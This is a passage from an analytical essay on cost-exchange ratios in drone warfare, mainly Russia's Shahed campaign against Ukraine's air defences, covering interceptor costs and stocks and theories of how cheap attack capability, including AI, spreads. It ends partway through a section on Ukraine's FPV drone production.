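# Cheap drones, expensive air defence and the spread of AI-enabled attack

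## What a cost-exchange ratio measures and what it is taken to predict

A cost-exchange ratio compares what a defender spends to stop one attacking weapon with what that weapon cost the attacker. The measure comes from the study of missile defence. Newspapers took it up during Russia's war against Ukraine, when Russia sent long-range drones costing tens of thousands of dollars each against cities that Ukraine defended in part with missiles costing a million dollars or more each. The same mismatch appeared in the Red Sea, where US Navy ships fired at drones launched at merchant ships by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. It appeared again in 2026, when Iran attacked American bases in the Gulf.

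Some analysts see cheap drones as the first large case of a wider change, in which inexpensive technology, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), makes effective attack possible for small states, armed groups and individuals. Their prediction relies heavily on the cost-exchange ratio, which leaves out a good deal.

### The weapons and what they cost

The word "drone" covers very different uncrewed machines. A one-way attack drone flies hundreds of kilometres to its target and explodes there. The main example is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself as the Geran-2. In *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, assumed a price of $35,000 for it but acknowledged that estimates vary. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is far smaller. Its pilot steers it using the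 video feed from its camera, and it is usually destroyed on impact. Kunertova (2025), in *Embracing Drone Diversity*, put the price of the FPV drones that Ukrainians assemble from commercial components at less than $500.

Defenders use interceptor missiles, which are guided missiles that destroy aircraft, other missiles or drones. The American Patriot system fires one that costs about $4 million, according to the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026). The missile fired by the shorter-range NASAMS system costs slightly over $1 million, according to CSIS. Interceptor drones, which are small, fast drones that destroy other drones in flight, are newer and much cheaper. Scharre gives a cost of about $15,000 for the Merops, an American model. Defenders also use machine guns and jamming, which uses radio signals to cut a drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation.

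At these prices, and ignoring misses, the ratio of interceptor cost to Shahed cost is about 114 to 1 for a Patriot missile, 29 to 1 for a NASAMS missile and 0.4 to 1 for a Merops. Whether drone attack favours the attacker on cost therefore depends on the defender's choice of weapon, which can change the ratio by a factor of more than 200.

### Three measures

Let *d* be the price of one interceptor and *p* the chance that it destroys the drone at which a crew fires it. A crew that fires once, looks, and fires again after a miss needs 1/*p* shots on average, so a kill costs *d*/*p*. Dividing by *a*, the price of the attacking drone, gives the cost-exchange ratio:

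*R* = *d* / (*p* × *a*)

When the ratio is above 1, the defender spends more on each drone it stops than the attacker spent on that drone. The ratio depends partly on how crews fire. A crew with no time for a second try may fire two interceptors at once. If each interceptor costs *d* and has probability *p* of stopping the drone, the engagement costs 2*d* and succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which raises the expected cost of a kill to 2*d* / (1 − (1 − *p*)²).

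The attacker has a different sum to do. What it wants to know is the cost per target struck, which charges every drone that fails to the ones that get through. If a share *q* of the drones fails, whether through interception, jamming or a bad engine, then

*C* = *a* / (1 − *q*)

The attacker's cost per hit rises steeply as the defence improves. When the defence stops 80 per cent of drones, the attacker pays for five drones per hit; at 90 per cent it pays for ten, and at 95 per cent for twenty. Going from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the attacker's cost per hit, although the defence stops only one-eighteenth more drones.

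*C* does not include the interceptor's price and *R* does not include *q*, so either can change without the other. A defender who replaces missiles with machine guns and stops the same share of drones lowers *R* but leaves *C* unchanged. A defender who buys many more million-dollar missiles may raise *C* sharply while *R* stays as high as before. People who cite one of the two as proof of who is winning are often making a claim that depends on the other.

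Neither measure settles whether a crew should fire. For that, let *V* be the damage that the drone would do if nobody stopped it. Firing pays when

*p* × *V* > *d*

provided that the defender can buy another interceptor at the same price before it needs one. Often it can't. Interceptor stock (how many interceptors a defender has ready, and how fast it can replace them) then matters more than price, because the true cost of a shot is the loss that the same missile could have prevented later. Call that loss *w*. When *w* is larger than *d*, the test becomes *p* × *V* > *w*.

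In an invented example, an attacker sends 100 drones that cost $25,000 each. The defender's interceptors cost $400,000 each and hit four times in five, so a kill costs $500,000 on average and *R* is 20. The defence stops 90 drones. The other ten get through where no launcher is in range and each hits a target, so the attacker has spent $2.5 million, or $250,000 per target struck.

Suppose each drone was heading for an electrical substation and would have done $2 million of damage. A shot prevents $1.6 million of damage on average and costs $400,000, so the crews are right to fire. Over the whole raid, the defender spends $45 million on interceptors and averts $180 million of damage, or four dollars for each dollar spent. But the attacker has spent only $2.5 million to impose a combined $65 million in interceptor costs and substation damage. Although the defence was worth having, the exchange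 is ruinous for the defender if the attacker can repeat it every night.

If the target is instead a barn worth $100,000, a shot prevents $80,000 of damage on average, and the crew should let the drone go. In a third case, the target is still the substation but interceptors are scarce. The crew expects cruise missiles later in the week, each able to do $10 million of damage. Its interceptors would stop a cruise missile 60 per cent of the time, and if the crew fires tonight, there is an even chance that the launcher will be empty by then. Keeping the interceptor is therefore worth $3 million, more than the $1.6 million from firing it tonight, so the crew should leave the drone to a gun or to jamming. *R* is 20 in all three cases.

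### What the ratio leaves out

Defence analysts have also criticised cost-exchange ratios for leaving out the value of what is being defended. Wes Rumbaugh's CSIS paper *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* examines the headline comparison from the Red Sea, a $2 million naval missile against a $2,000 Houthi drone. The missiles were protecting both the warships and commercial ships on a route that carried about a tenth of the world's seaborne trade in 2023. When the destroyer USS *Gravely* stopped an anti-ship cruise missile with its rapid-fire gun, the ammunition probably cost less than the missile, but the missile had come within a mile of a ship worth roughly $2 billion and its crew. Ships are also limited to the weapons they loaded in port, and commanders load for the most dangerous threat they might meet, so they end up using expensive weapons against drones.

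Interceptors tend to cost more than the weapons they stop partly because catching a fast-moving target takes speed, range and sophisticated guidance. By Rumbaugh's reading of American budget documents, US defensive missiles cost roughly twice as much as offensive ones on average. In Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, Peter Mitchell, an army air defence officer, agreed that firing Patriot missiles at $500 drones is unsustainable, but worried that reasoning from cost ratios would spread to purchases of defences against ballistic missiles, for which no cheap substitute exists. A $4 million interceptor looks less expensive when compared with the $2.5 billion destroyer it protects. JAPCC's *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, from a NATO centre for the study of air power, found ratios from 2:1 up to 100:1 in the Red Sea and argued for counting the value saved as well.

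The current debate follows an older one about missile defence. American critics have long asked whether a system is "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defence costs less than the attacker must spend to offset the addition. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objected that critics apply this test only to missile defence and have largely forgotten the strategic context.

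The objections are good ones about any single shot but weaker about a long war. Each interceptor in the invented raid paid for itself four times over, but a defender who can afford to stop only fifty such raids will still lose the fifty-first. The outcome then depends on how the two budgets compare, how fast each side's factories work, and whether the defender can use the time for something else. Rumbaugh concedes that the United States could not go on intercepting Houthi missiles indefinitely, and that air defence gives it time to end the threat by other means. The ratio is therefore best read as a measure of how quickly a defender will use up its money or its stock of interceptors if nothing changes.

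The ratio is hard to compute even for that purpose. When CSIS analysed Russia's drone strikes up to the end of 2024, the data did not show which weapon had stopped which drone, so CSIS could not work out a cost-exchange ratio and instead reported a cost per target struck of roughly $350,000. The mix of weapons can change the ratio substantially. If guns costing $5,000 per kill had stopped half the drones in the example above, the average kill would have cost $252,500 and *R* would have been about 10, half the ratio calculated from the missile's price alone.

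### The prediction, step by step

The argument from drones to AI-enabled attack rarely appears whole. Put together from the people who make parts of it, it runs like this:

1. In Ukraine, cheap attack beat costly defence.
2. The parts of a cheap attack are on open sale.
3. AI removes the remaining need for skill.
4. So the capability to attack effectively will spread widely and cheaply, including to low-resource actors, meaning attackers without a state's budget, industry or trained staff.

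Scharre comes closest to stating the whole argument. He argues that affordable drones and AI are letting smaller states and non-state groups "punch above their weight", that the United States cannot stop rivals from fielding cheap drones in quantity, and that every military and non-state group will have AI tools like those the US military now uses to analyse intelligence and plan strikes. His reason is that commercial companies, not governments, make the technology, and their products spread fast. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, adds the step about skill, writing about terrorists and freely available models.

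A guest commentator for RUSI, a London defence institute, stated the opening premise bluntly, claiming that the wars in Iran and Ukraine show that cheap mass defeats expensive platforms. "Defeats" could mean that *R* is far above 1, that *C* is lower for drones than for other weapons, or that the attacker got what it wanted from the campaign. An attacker can have a good *C* and still lose its war. Around nine in ten of the Shaheds that CSIS counted failed to reach a target.

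The claim about parts is the best supported. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, explains the fall in prices with Jevons's paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient coal engines raised demand for coal. As sensors became cheaper, people found new uses for them, which drew investment that made sensors cheaper again. A satellite-navigation receiver now costs 0.13 per cent of what the US Army's portable set cost in 1980. But a group that can afford a weapon may still not find it worth using. Kunertova notes that the Taliban flew small drones against the Afghan army, then disbanded their drone unit after taking power in 2021. The open, rural terrain and the supply of roadside bombs and suicide bombers, which were cheaper still, were probably major reasons.

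There is less evidence about skill. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine carry some AI, but that each still needs at least one human pilot and often a crew. He adds that software-only AI tools are simpler to build and scale. If so, the drone war may be a poor guide to AI-assisted hacking, and relying on it could understate the danger, because each attack requires a newly built drone, whereas a program can be copied for almost nothing.

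In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) list the software factors that govern diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who first had it to others who can use it effectively. These include who may use a system, how easily they can alter it, and whether its makers released it openly or in stages. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, are at the permissive end of all three. Corsi and colleagues argue that attackers often have the easier job, since exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. But they treat the technology itself as broadly neutral, and a tool that finds weaknesses also helps the people who repair them.

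The four steps leave out the defender's response. The conclusion follows only if defence stays about as expensive as it was when the attack first worked, which the premises do not guarantee.

### Theories of how attack capability spreads

Scholars of military power were arguing about diffusion well before the Shahed, and their theories give different expectations that the cases can check.

The idea most favourable to the prediction is "precise mass", a term that the political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, uses for accurate, comparatively cheap uncrewed weapons that an army can field in great numbers. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) explains why accurate long-range attack stayed close to an American monopoly for decades. It required sensors to find a target, aircraft or ships to carry weapons, and guided munitions. Most of these were very expensive,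 and using them together took highly trained people and suitable doctrine, the settled methods by which a military fights. Then manufacturing improved, knowledge of guidance spread, commercial satellites appeared, and autonomy and AI advanced, so the basics are now "readily available to state and non-state actors".

Horowitz and Schwartz's evidence includes the Houthis, who use Iranian one-way attack drones and build versions of their own. They think a success rate of 10 or 20 per cent is enough for an attacker with cheap drones to keep going, which restates the formula for *C* in words. On this view, weak actors should quickly gain the ability to attack accurately, and defenders who rely on million-dollar missiles should lose ground until they buy cheap weapons too. Horowitz and Schwartz still expect submarines and stealth aircraft to keep their value, because an enemy has to find them before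 it can attack them with a swarm.

Horowitz's own earlier work suggests what could slow adoption. His adoption-capacity theory, from the book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, holds that how fast a military adopts an innovation depends on how much money it requires and how far the organisation must change to use it at scale. Aircraft carriers illustrate the effect of organisation. Scharre recounts that Britain had them first but fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because it had put the Royal Air Force in charge of naval aviation.

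By Scharre's figures, Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000, although the US economy is about 140 times as large. Under the theory, established powers do not always have the advantage, because an armed group with few settled routines may have less to unlearn than an old army. *The Proliferation of Drone Warfare*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, applied the theory to drones and concluded that their economics and organisation may make them more likely to be adopted than other high-tech weapons.

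In Horowitz's account, the financial barrier has collapsed (precise mass) but an organisational one remains (adoption capacity). Spread should therefore be wide but uneven, with effective use concentrated in groups that can train, supply and reorganise themselves. It is unclear how much of that work AI can take over.

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli challenged the assumption, common among scholars of international relations, that military hardware spreads easily. They summarised their argument for a general audience in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* (2016), writing that drones need complex and costly supporting architecture, and operators with experience in coordinating large numbers of very advanced machines. They concluded that many countries would struggle to meet these requirements, and that drones would neither promote war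 between countries nor redistribute military power. Replying to critics in The Diplomat, in *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), they added that drones at the time were vulnerable to rifle shots and off-the-shelf software. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) later questioned the idea of a drone revolution in war more broadly.

Most armed drones in 2016 were large aircraft on the American model, with satellite links and ground crews. Gilli and Gilli's argument about infrastructure fits those much better than it fits a $500 quadcopter, and anyone who concluded from it that drones would stay marginal was wrong. Their point about support may have held up better. If it is right, successful users should have workshops, trained pilots, intelligence and usually a state's backing, while buyers who get only the weapon should gain little from it.

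All three theories concern who gets a capability. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens as both sides get more of it. In their standard example, a defended border, growth in both armies helps the attacker at first, because the line has gaps where the attacker can concentrate forces. Once the defender has enough troops to fill the whole line, further growth helps the defender, because defending a point is easier than storming it.

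They found the same pattern in a simple model of software flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search at random with equal effort, measured as the number of flaws each finds on average. The attacker gains from the flaws it finds and the defender misses. These average 1.6 at an effort of two, peak at 2.5 at five, fall back to 1.6 at eight, and reach zero at ten, when the defender finds every flaw. Better automated search has the same effect as more effort on both sides. For the attacker's gain to fall this way, however, defenders must find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, so it leaves out the cost of repair.

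Missiles are the exception. If an attacker fires *A* missiles and the defender spreads *D* interceptors evenly among them, *A* × (1 − *p*)^(*D*/*A*) missiles get past on average, where *p* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target. With two interceptors per missile and *p* at 0.8, 4 missiles in 100 get past. If both sides grow tenfold, 40 in 1,000 get past, which is the same percentage but ten times as many explosions. Only a barrage of interceptors too dense to penetrate could reverse this, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that one is possible, since the interceptors would interfere with one another. They concluded that missile defence probably favours the attacker more and more as both sides spend more.

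They were less sure about drones. Defending drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so it is easier to imagine them filling the air around a target. They judged an eventual swing to the defence "plausible but far from certain", and only where the defence relies mainly on drones. They expected growing swarms to help attackers at first. They wrote this in 2019, when swarm attacks were still speculative.

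### Four questions for each case

These disagreements can be examined by asking the same four questions of each campaign, from Ukraine to AI-assisted hacking. The first is what the attack cost per target struck, including failures, along with the cost-exchange ratio where records show which weapon stopped the attack. The second is what the attacker needed besides the weapon. A short list supports the precise mass argument over Gilli and Gilli's, while a long one means the weapon's price was never the main barrier. The third and fourth are how the defence responded and whether its cost per kill fell, which show whether the campaign fits the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

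How long the advantage lasted is the hardest question to answer, because both sides keep changing their weapons and neither publishes reliable figures. A reasonable rule is to count from when a weapon first gets through at a price the defender cannot match until either the attacker's cost per target struck has risen well above its starting level or the defender can stop the weapon for less than the weapon costs. For AI, the adaptation time also matters. This is the period between a capability's first appearance in a few hands and its wide availability, during which defenders can prepare.

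## Shahed drones against missile defences, 2022 to 2024

When Russia began launching Shaheds at Ukraine in September 2022, it had to buy them from Iran. That November the two governments agreed that Iran would hand over production documents and software so that Russia could learn to build the drone itself, the Ukrainian defence site Militarnyi reported from leaked files. Russia put the factory in the Alabuga Special Economic Zone in Tatarstan, more than 1,300 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. The factory made 2,738 drones in 2023 and 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024, according to CNN figures cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia ramps up production of Shahed drones, decoys at Tatarstan plant* (2024).

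Russia launched more Shaheds as production increased. Ukraine's air force counted 3,700 Shaheds between September 2022 and December 2023, according to Fakty's *They shoot down most of the Shahed* (2023). CNN's monthly count rose from about 400 in May 2024 to more than 2,400 in November, according to Online.UA's *Russia scales up production of shaheeds at Alabuga factory in Tatarstan*. CSIS calculated in *Drone Saturation* that the weekly average rose from about 130 before September 2024 to roughly 1,100 within six months. Over seven months Russia never went three full days without a launch.

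Although each drone was cheap, the leaked files put the whole deal with Iran, including technology and equipment, at $1.75 billion, and Russia paid part of it with more than two tonnes of gold. Alabuga drew workers from Africa and parts from China. Russia also built a station there with a direct rail link to China, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group (Stepanenko, Gibson and colleagues (2024), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 27, 2024*). A low-resource actor could copy very little of this, and could at most receive finished drones from a state that had done the work, as the Houthis did from Iran.

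### What a Shahed costs

Published figures for one Shahed drone run from $4,000 to $375,000. Early press reports put it at about $20,000. In early 2024, a hacking group released files that it said it had taken from a front company of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Defense One (2024) reported that, according to the files, Iran asked for $375,000 per drone and settled for $193,000 on an order of 6,000. The War Zone, in *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?*, reported that the projected cost fell to about $48,800 once Russia made nearly everything itself. The War Zone could not confirm that the files were genuine, but Ukrainian intelligence later gave CNN similar numbers, about $200,000 in 2022 and $70,000 in 2025, which UNN repeated in *Russia wants to produce over 6,000 "Shaheds" per month*.

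The price of the engine is the strongest reason to doubt the lowest estimates of a Shahed's cost. Francisco Serra-Martins, who runs a Ukrainian drone maker, told The War Zone that a 50-horsepower engine rarely sells for under $10,000, and a Chinese supplier was advertising the model used in the Shahed for $13,580. CSIS still thought the low estimates were realistic for 2024, because Russia had simplified the drone to make more of them. A Shahed that Ukrainians brought down in October 2024 had an engine with no starter or flywheel. CSIS used a figure of $35,000, midway between $20,000 and the often quoted $50,000, and considered it conservatively high.

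Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) argues that Iranian-built Shaheds cost far less than LUCAS, the American copy. LUCAS costs $35,000 to make, but it is more advanced and American labour is much more expensive. Similar tractors cost about five times as much to make in the United States as in Iran, and the same factor would put a Shahed at $7,000. A contact in Tehran gave an unverified figure of about $4,000. According to the article, the fall of Iran's currency makes any dollar price look too small. These estimates are a weak guide to what Russia pays to make Shaheds at Alabuga.

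Estimates of a Shahed's cost differ partly because they count different things. Kyiv Independent's *How much does a Russian drone attack on Ukraine cost?* (2025) points out that the figure depends on when Russia acquired the drone and on whether one wants its purchase price or the cost of replacing it. For a Russian commander deciding whether to launch, only the replacement cost matters, and by 2024 it was probably between $20,000 and $80,000. Anyone starting such a campaign from nothing would also have to count the licence and the factory.

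### The CSIS calculation

CSIS worked from the daily reports that Ukraine's air force posts on social media. Between 28 September 2022 and 28 December 2024 Russia launched more than 19,000 missiles and drones, of which over 14,700 were one-way attack drones. Around 90 per cent of the drones failed, which gives the cost per target struck mentioned earlier:

*C* = $35,000 / (1 − 0.9) = $350,000

On these assumptions, Russia spent about $515 million on drones over the whole campaign and achieved about 1,470 hits. The same money would buy about 170 Patriot missiles.

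Russia's missiles got through much more often than its Shahed drones. The ground-launched Iskander-M did so 89.9 per cent of the time and the bomber-launched Kh-22 94.6 per cent. But the missiles are so expensive that even the most cost-effective, probably the Kh-22, cost around $1 million per target struck. The table repeats the calculation for other drone prices, keeping the 90 per cent figure, and adds the ratio for a single $3 million Patriot missile that hits.

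| Price of one Shahed | Where the price comes from | Cost per target struck | Patriot missile to drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | early press reports | $200,000 | 150 to 1 |
| $35,000 | assumption by CSIS | $350,000 | 85 to 1 |
| $80,000 | a British analyst who examined a captured drone in 2022 | $800,000 | 38 to 1 |
| $193,000 | leaked contract with Iran | $1.9 million | 16 to 1 |

The finding that drones were Russia's cheapest way of hitting a distant target holds at a price of $20,000 or $80,000 per drone but not above $100,000. The drones Russia bought from Iran cost more than that, so the Shahed became the cheapest option only once Russia was making its own. Ukraine's air force said it had destroyed 2,900 of the 3,700 drones launched by December 2023, so at most 22 per cent got through. At $200,000 each, that is at least $925,000 per target struck, close to the figure for the Kh-22.

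The 90 per cent is also open to doubt because it comes from the force whose performance it measures. In August 2024 General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, published totals for the whole war in which only 66 per cent of strike drones had been shot down, as Wilk and Nieczypor (2024) reported in *Ukraine prepares to strike Korenevo and Russia has its sights on Pokrovsk*. That figure should not go into the formula, where it would lower the cost per target struck to about $103,000, because the General Staff had counted Shaheds together with Lancets, small drones that Russia uses along the front and that are hard to shoot down, according to *11919 attacks during the war, or 26 per day*. Syrskyi's figure for cruise missiles is more worrying, at 56 per cent when the air force's bulletins had rarely given less than 80. If the bulletins overstated drone interceptions in the same way,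 Russia paid less per hit than CSIS calculated.

Decoys make the cost per hit harder to estimate. From mid-2024 Alabuga also made plywood and foam drones that look like Shaheds on radar, at about a tenth of the price. Britain's Ministry of Defence judged that they made up as many as 50 to 60 per cent of launches from September to November 2024, in an update that the Kyiv Post carried. The air force data did not separate decoys from armed drones. If a quarter of the 14,700 drones were decoys costing $3,500 each, the average drone cost about $27,000. That share is roughly what follows if half of the drones launched in the last four months were decoys. If every drone that got through was armed, Russia paid $271,000 per target struck. If decoys got through as often as armed drones, a quarter of the "hits" did little or no damage, and each hit by an armed drone cost about $362,000. CSIS expected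 decoys to make Russia's position better than its estimate, which is true only in the first case.

A Shahed also carries a much smaller payload than a Kh-22 missile. CSIS puts the payloads at 110 pounds and about 2,200 pounds, so Russia paid roughly $3,200 per pound delivered by drone and $450 per pound delivered by missile. A 110-pound payload is enough for many targets, but the drone loses its price advantage against large or hardened ones.

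### The ratio of 85 to 1

The number that made the Shahed famous sets the drone against a Patriot missile. CSIS puts the PAC-3, the newer Patriot interceptor, at over $3 million, and $3 million divided by $35,000 is just over 85. (Scharre's price of $4 million gave the 114 to 1 mentioned earlier.)

This ratio assumes that one missile always hits. If a crew fires two at every drone, the ratio doubles to just over 170 to 1. If each missile hits 80 per cent of the time, a pair stops the drone 96 per cent of the time, a kill costs $6.25 million on average, and the ratio is about 179 to 1. At the same hit rate, a crew with time to check the result of one missile before firing another would lower the ratio to 107 to 1.

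The ratio can also be much lower. In February 2025 a CSIS mailing, *By The Numbers* (2025), compared the $350,000 cost per target struck with the price of a Patriot missile, which makes the gap less than 9 to 1. This sets the cost of a hit against the price of a shot, which is the right comparison when a drone has slipped past every other defence and is certain to hit. Shooting it down then prevents a hit that Russia would need ten more drones to replace. If the drone would have missed anyway, the missile achieves nothing. A Patriot shot is therefore worth much more as a last resort than as a first one, whatever the drone costs.

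### Who stopped the Shaheds

Ukraine can have fired Patriot missiles at very few Shaheds. It had received about 600 of the missiles in four years of full-scale war, its defence ministry said in a March 2026 post quoted by Dawn. Dmytro Lytvyn, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, gave the same number (Ukrainian News' *Zelenskyy announces number of Patriot missiles transferred to Ukraine*). If Ukrainian crews had fired all 600 before the end of 2024, each at a different drone, they would have engaged 4 per cent of the 14,700 drones. They kept their most expensive Western systems mostly for use against missiles, according to DW's *Ukrainian air defense fights on*.

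Ukraine shot down the drones largely with cheaper weapons. Mobile fire groups, usually soldiers on pick-up trucks with machine guns or portable missiles, have about ten seconds to find a passing Shahed and hit it. In a November 2023 raid, they shot down 40 per cent of the more than 70 drones destroyed (Ukrinform's *Drone attack*). The air force counted 1,953 of 2,277 Shaheds shot down in roughly the first half of 2024, over 80 per cent of them by mobile groups (UNN's *On the account of mobile Fire groups more than 80%* (2024)). Ukraine also relied on Germany's Gepard, an armoured vehicle with a radar and rapid-fire guns. Serhiy Naiev, a Ukrainian commander, said that it did not miss a single Shahed (Ukrinform's *Naiev*), although he said this while thanking the Germans for it.

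Jamming stopped a growing share of the drones. On 2 October 2024 Ukraine reported that 23 of 105 drones had been "lost" to electronic interference, and on the night of 1 December it reported 50 of 110, or 45 per cent (Ukrinform, *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, 2024). In December as a whole, Ukraine shot down 53 per cent of about 1,700 drones, and the rest were jammed or strayed off course without posing a serious threat, according to another British update in the Kyiv Post.

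No one has published what these kills cost, but a rough estimate is possible. If guns made four kills in five at $5,000 each, and $1 million NASAMS missiles made the rest, the average kill cost $204,000 and the ratio was about 6 to 1. If jamming also sent nearly half of the drones astray at almost no cost, the ratio was about 3 to 1. Both are far below 85 to 1 but still unfavourable to Ukraine. Without jamming, the ratio falls to 1 to 1 at these prices only if missiles make no more than 3 kills in 100. CSIS wrote in *Drone Saturation* that Ukraine had kept a favourable cost-exchange ratio, but did not give the figures behind that claim. That would require very few kills by expensive missiles, or a more expensive Shahed. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the crews, who had to be in position every night whether or not a drone came, and of the tens of thousands of acoustic sensors used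 to locate the drones.

### Drones and missiles in the same raid

Cost per target struck counts only a drone's own hits. CSIS judges that Russia uses Shaheds as much to saturate the defence as to attack targets, because they clutter radar screens and force commanders to choose where to send their better missiles. In 2022, large mixed raids averaged around 100 weapons and came about once a month. By 2025 they averaged nearly 300 weapons, and by the middle of that year they came every eight days (CSIS's *The New Salvo War* (2025)).

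The raid of 26 August 2024 shows how hard it is to work out whether the drones were worth their cost. Ukraine's air force reported 109 drones and 127 missiles, and said it had shot down 99 and 102 of them, according to Wilk and Nieczypor. Russia still hit about 30 energy facilities in 15 regions, and the whole country had emergency power cuts. Judged on their own, the drones did badly. But 109 Shaheds cost $3.8 million, and Russia was paying at least $1 million for each target it struck by missile. If the drones helped four more missiles get through, they were worth their cost even if none of them hit anything. Only the Ukrainian air force might know whether they did.

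### Mitchell's objection and the limits of stock

Peter Mitchell argues in a Modern War Institute article that an interceptor's cost should be weighed against the loss it prevents. He sees air defence as a problem of reliability, because a single failure can be disastrous. His main example is Iran's attack on Israel with 200 ballistic missiles in October 2024. If a tenth of them had reached Israeli cities, twenty 750-kilogram warheads would have exploded there. He also credits a Ukrainian Patriot crew with destroying a Russian A-50 radar aircraft worth $350 million. At $4 million a missile, the exchange was about 87 to 1 in the defender's favour, almost the reverse of the Shahed ratio. Patriots also keep enemy bombers away, a benefit not included in counts of interceptions.

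He is right about ballistic missiles and aircraft, and he concedes the point about cheap drones. By his test, a $3 million missile that hits four times in five is worth firing at a Shahed if the drone would otherwise do more than $3.75 million of damage. If half of the drones on the radar are decoys and the crew cannot tell which, each armed one would have to threaten more than $7.5 million of damage. Some targets in a city are worth that, but a crew that fired at everything would waste most of its missiles.

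The stronger reply is that interceptors are in short supply. American factories were making 137 AIM-9X missiles a month (the type CSIS priced for NASAMS), up 18 per cent, and 48 PAC-3s, up 116 per cent. Alabuga was making about 640 armed drones a month in 2024, not counting decoys. At one missile per drone, a year's output of PAC-3s at 48 a month (576 missiles) would have covered about one week of Russian launches in November 2024. Nearly 20 other countries also use the Patriot. Other figures for PAC-3 output are close to CSIS's. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, built just over 500 of the newest version in 2024 (Defence Industry Europe's *Lockheed Martin ramps up production of PAC-3 MSE*), and the Department of Defense (2023) planned to go from 500 to 550 a year starting at the end of 2023.

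More money would not have fixed this quickly. The United States had bought an average of nearly 270 of these missiles a year over the decade to 2024, but the number varied so much from budget to budget that manufacturers had little reason to invest in bigger plants (CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*). Lockheed Martin (2026) has since agreed to raise production from about 600 a year to 2,000 over seven years. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that missiles in the Army's 2027 budget request should begin to arrive in May 2029. The shortage became general in 2026, when the war with Iran cut the American stock of Patriot missiles from more than 2,300 to around 800 (NPR's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026)).

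Mitchell and the people who worry about stock would, I think, give a Ukrainian battery commander the same order.

 

Yurii Ihnat, the air force's spokesman, said in December 2023 that every Shahed the gun teams shot down saved a guided missile for use against a cruise missile or to keep Russian aircraft out of Ukrainian airspace.

### Was Russia winning the exchange?

The claim was still being made in 2025, when Re: Russia's *Missile-Financial Balance* described a growing imbalance between cheap Russian attacks and the far more expensive defences needed to stop them. Part of the claim holds. By 2024 the Shahed was the cheapest way for Russia to hit targets deep inside Ukraine, at any plausible price for a drone made at Alabuga, and Western factories had no prospect of producing a missile for every drone. Ukraine probably also spent more on stopping the average Shahed than Russia spent on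 building it, but only by a single-digit multiple, and a different guess about the share shot down by missiles could eliminate that difference.

The 85 to 1 cost ratio is a poor description of the campaign because it applies to a shot that Ukraine seldom took, and mostly could not have taken. According to CSIS, Russia wanted the raids to force Kyiv into negotiations on Russian terms. Although hits were cheap, two years of raids had not achieved this by the end of 2024.

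By early 2024 a well-placed gun crew could stop a Shahed for less than the drone cost. Wherever there were enough crews, that met the test for the end of the attacker's advantage. Russia responded by launching more drones and changing how they flew. Syrskyi later put the mobile groups' share at 40 per cent (Militarnyi's *Syrsky*), and by mid-2025 the proportion of Shaheds reaching a target had nearly doubled, to 20 per cent. At $35,000 a drone, that nearly halved Russia's cost per target struck, to $175,000.

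## FPV drones at the front in Ukraine

Ukraine's army got its FPV drones largely through volunteers, whereas Russia got the Shahed through a $1.75 billion deal between governments. Hobbyists had flown FPV drones in races before the war, and Ukrainians began arming them at home because the army was short of money and shells. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine dates their arrival on the battlefield to 2023 and calls it a response to the shortage of artillery ammunition. *Game of drones* (2025), by the Warsaw think tank OSW, describes how public fundraising paid for workshops that supplied individual units. Scattered workshops were harder for Russia to destroy than a factory, and each could build what its unit asked for. But quality varied widely, and Ukraine's drone forces came to operate more than 250 models.

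OSW counted 41 new aircraft makers registered in 2022 and 183 in 2024, with drones accounting for nearly all of the growth. In 2024 the government contracted for 1.6 million drones for 114 billion hryvnias, or about $1,700 each, an average that presumably includes models much more expensive than an FPV. The 2025 state budget set aside about $18.5 billion for Ukrainian-made drones.

Production figures are hard to compare because some count every drone and others only FPVs. According to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, seven companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. OSW puts the total for all types at 2.2 million in 2024. For 2025, Molloy gives 4.5 million FPVs, whereas OSW expected about 4.5 million drones of all types, including a little over 2 million FPVs. Ihor Fedirko, who heads a Ukrainian arms makers' association, said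 in RBC-Ukraine's *Як FPV-дрони створили в Україні нову оборонну галузь* that the armed forces received 3 million FPVs that year. His figure is easier to reconcile than 4.5 million with Molloy's estimate that they used just over 200,000 a month.

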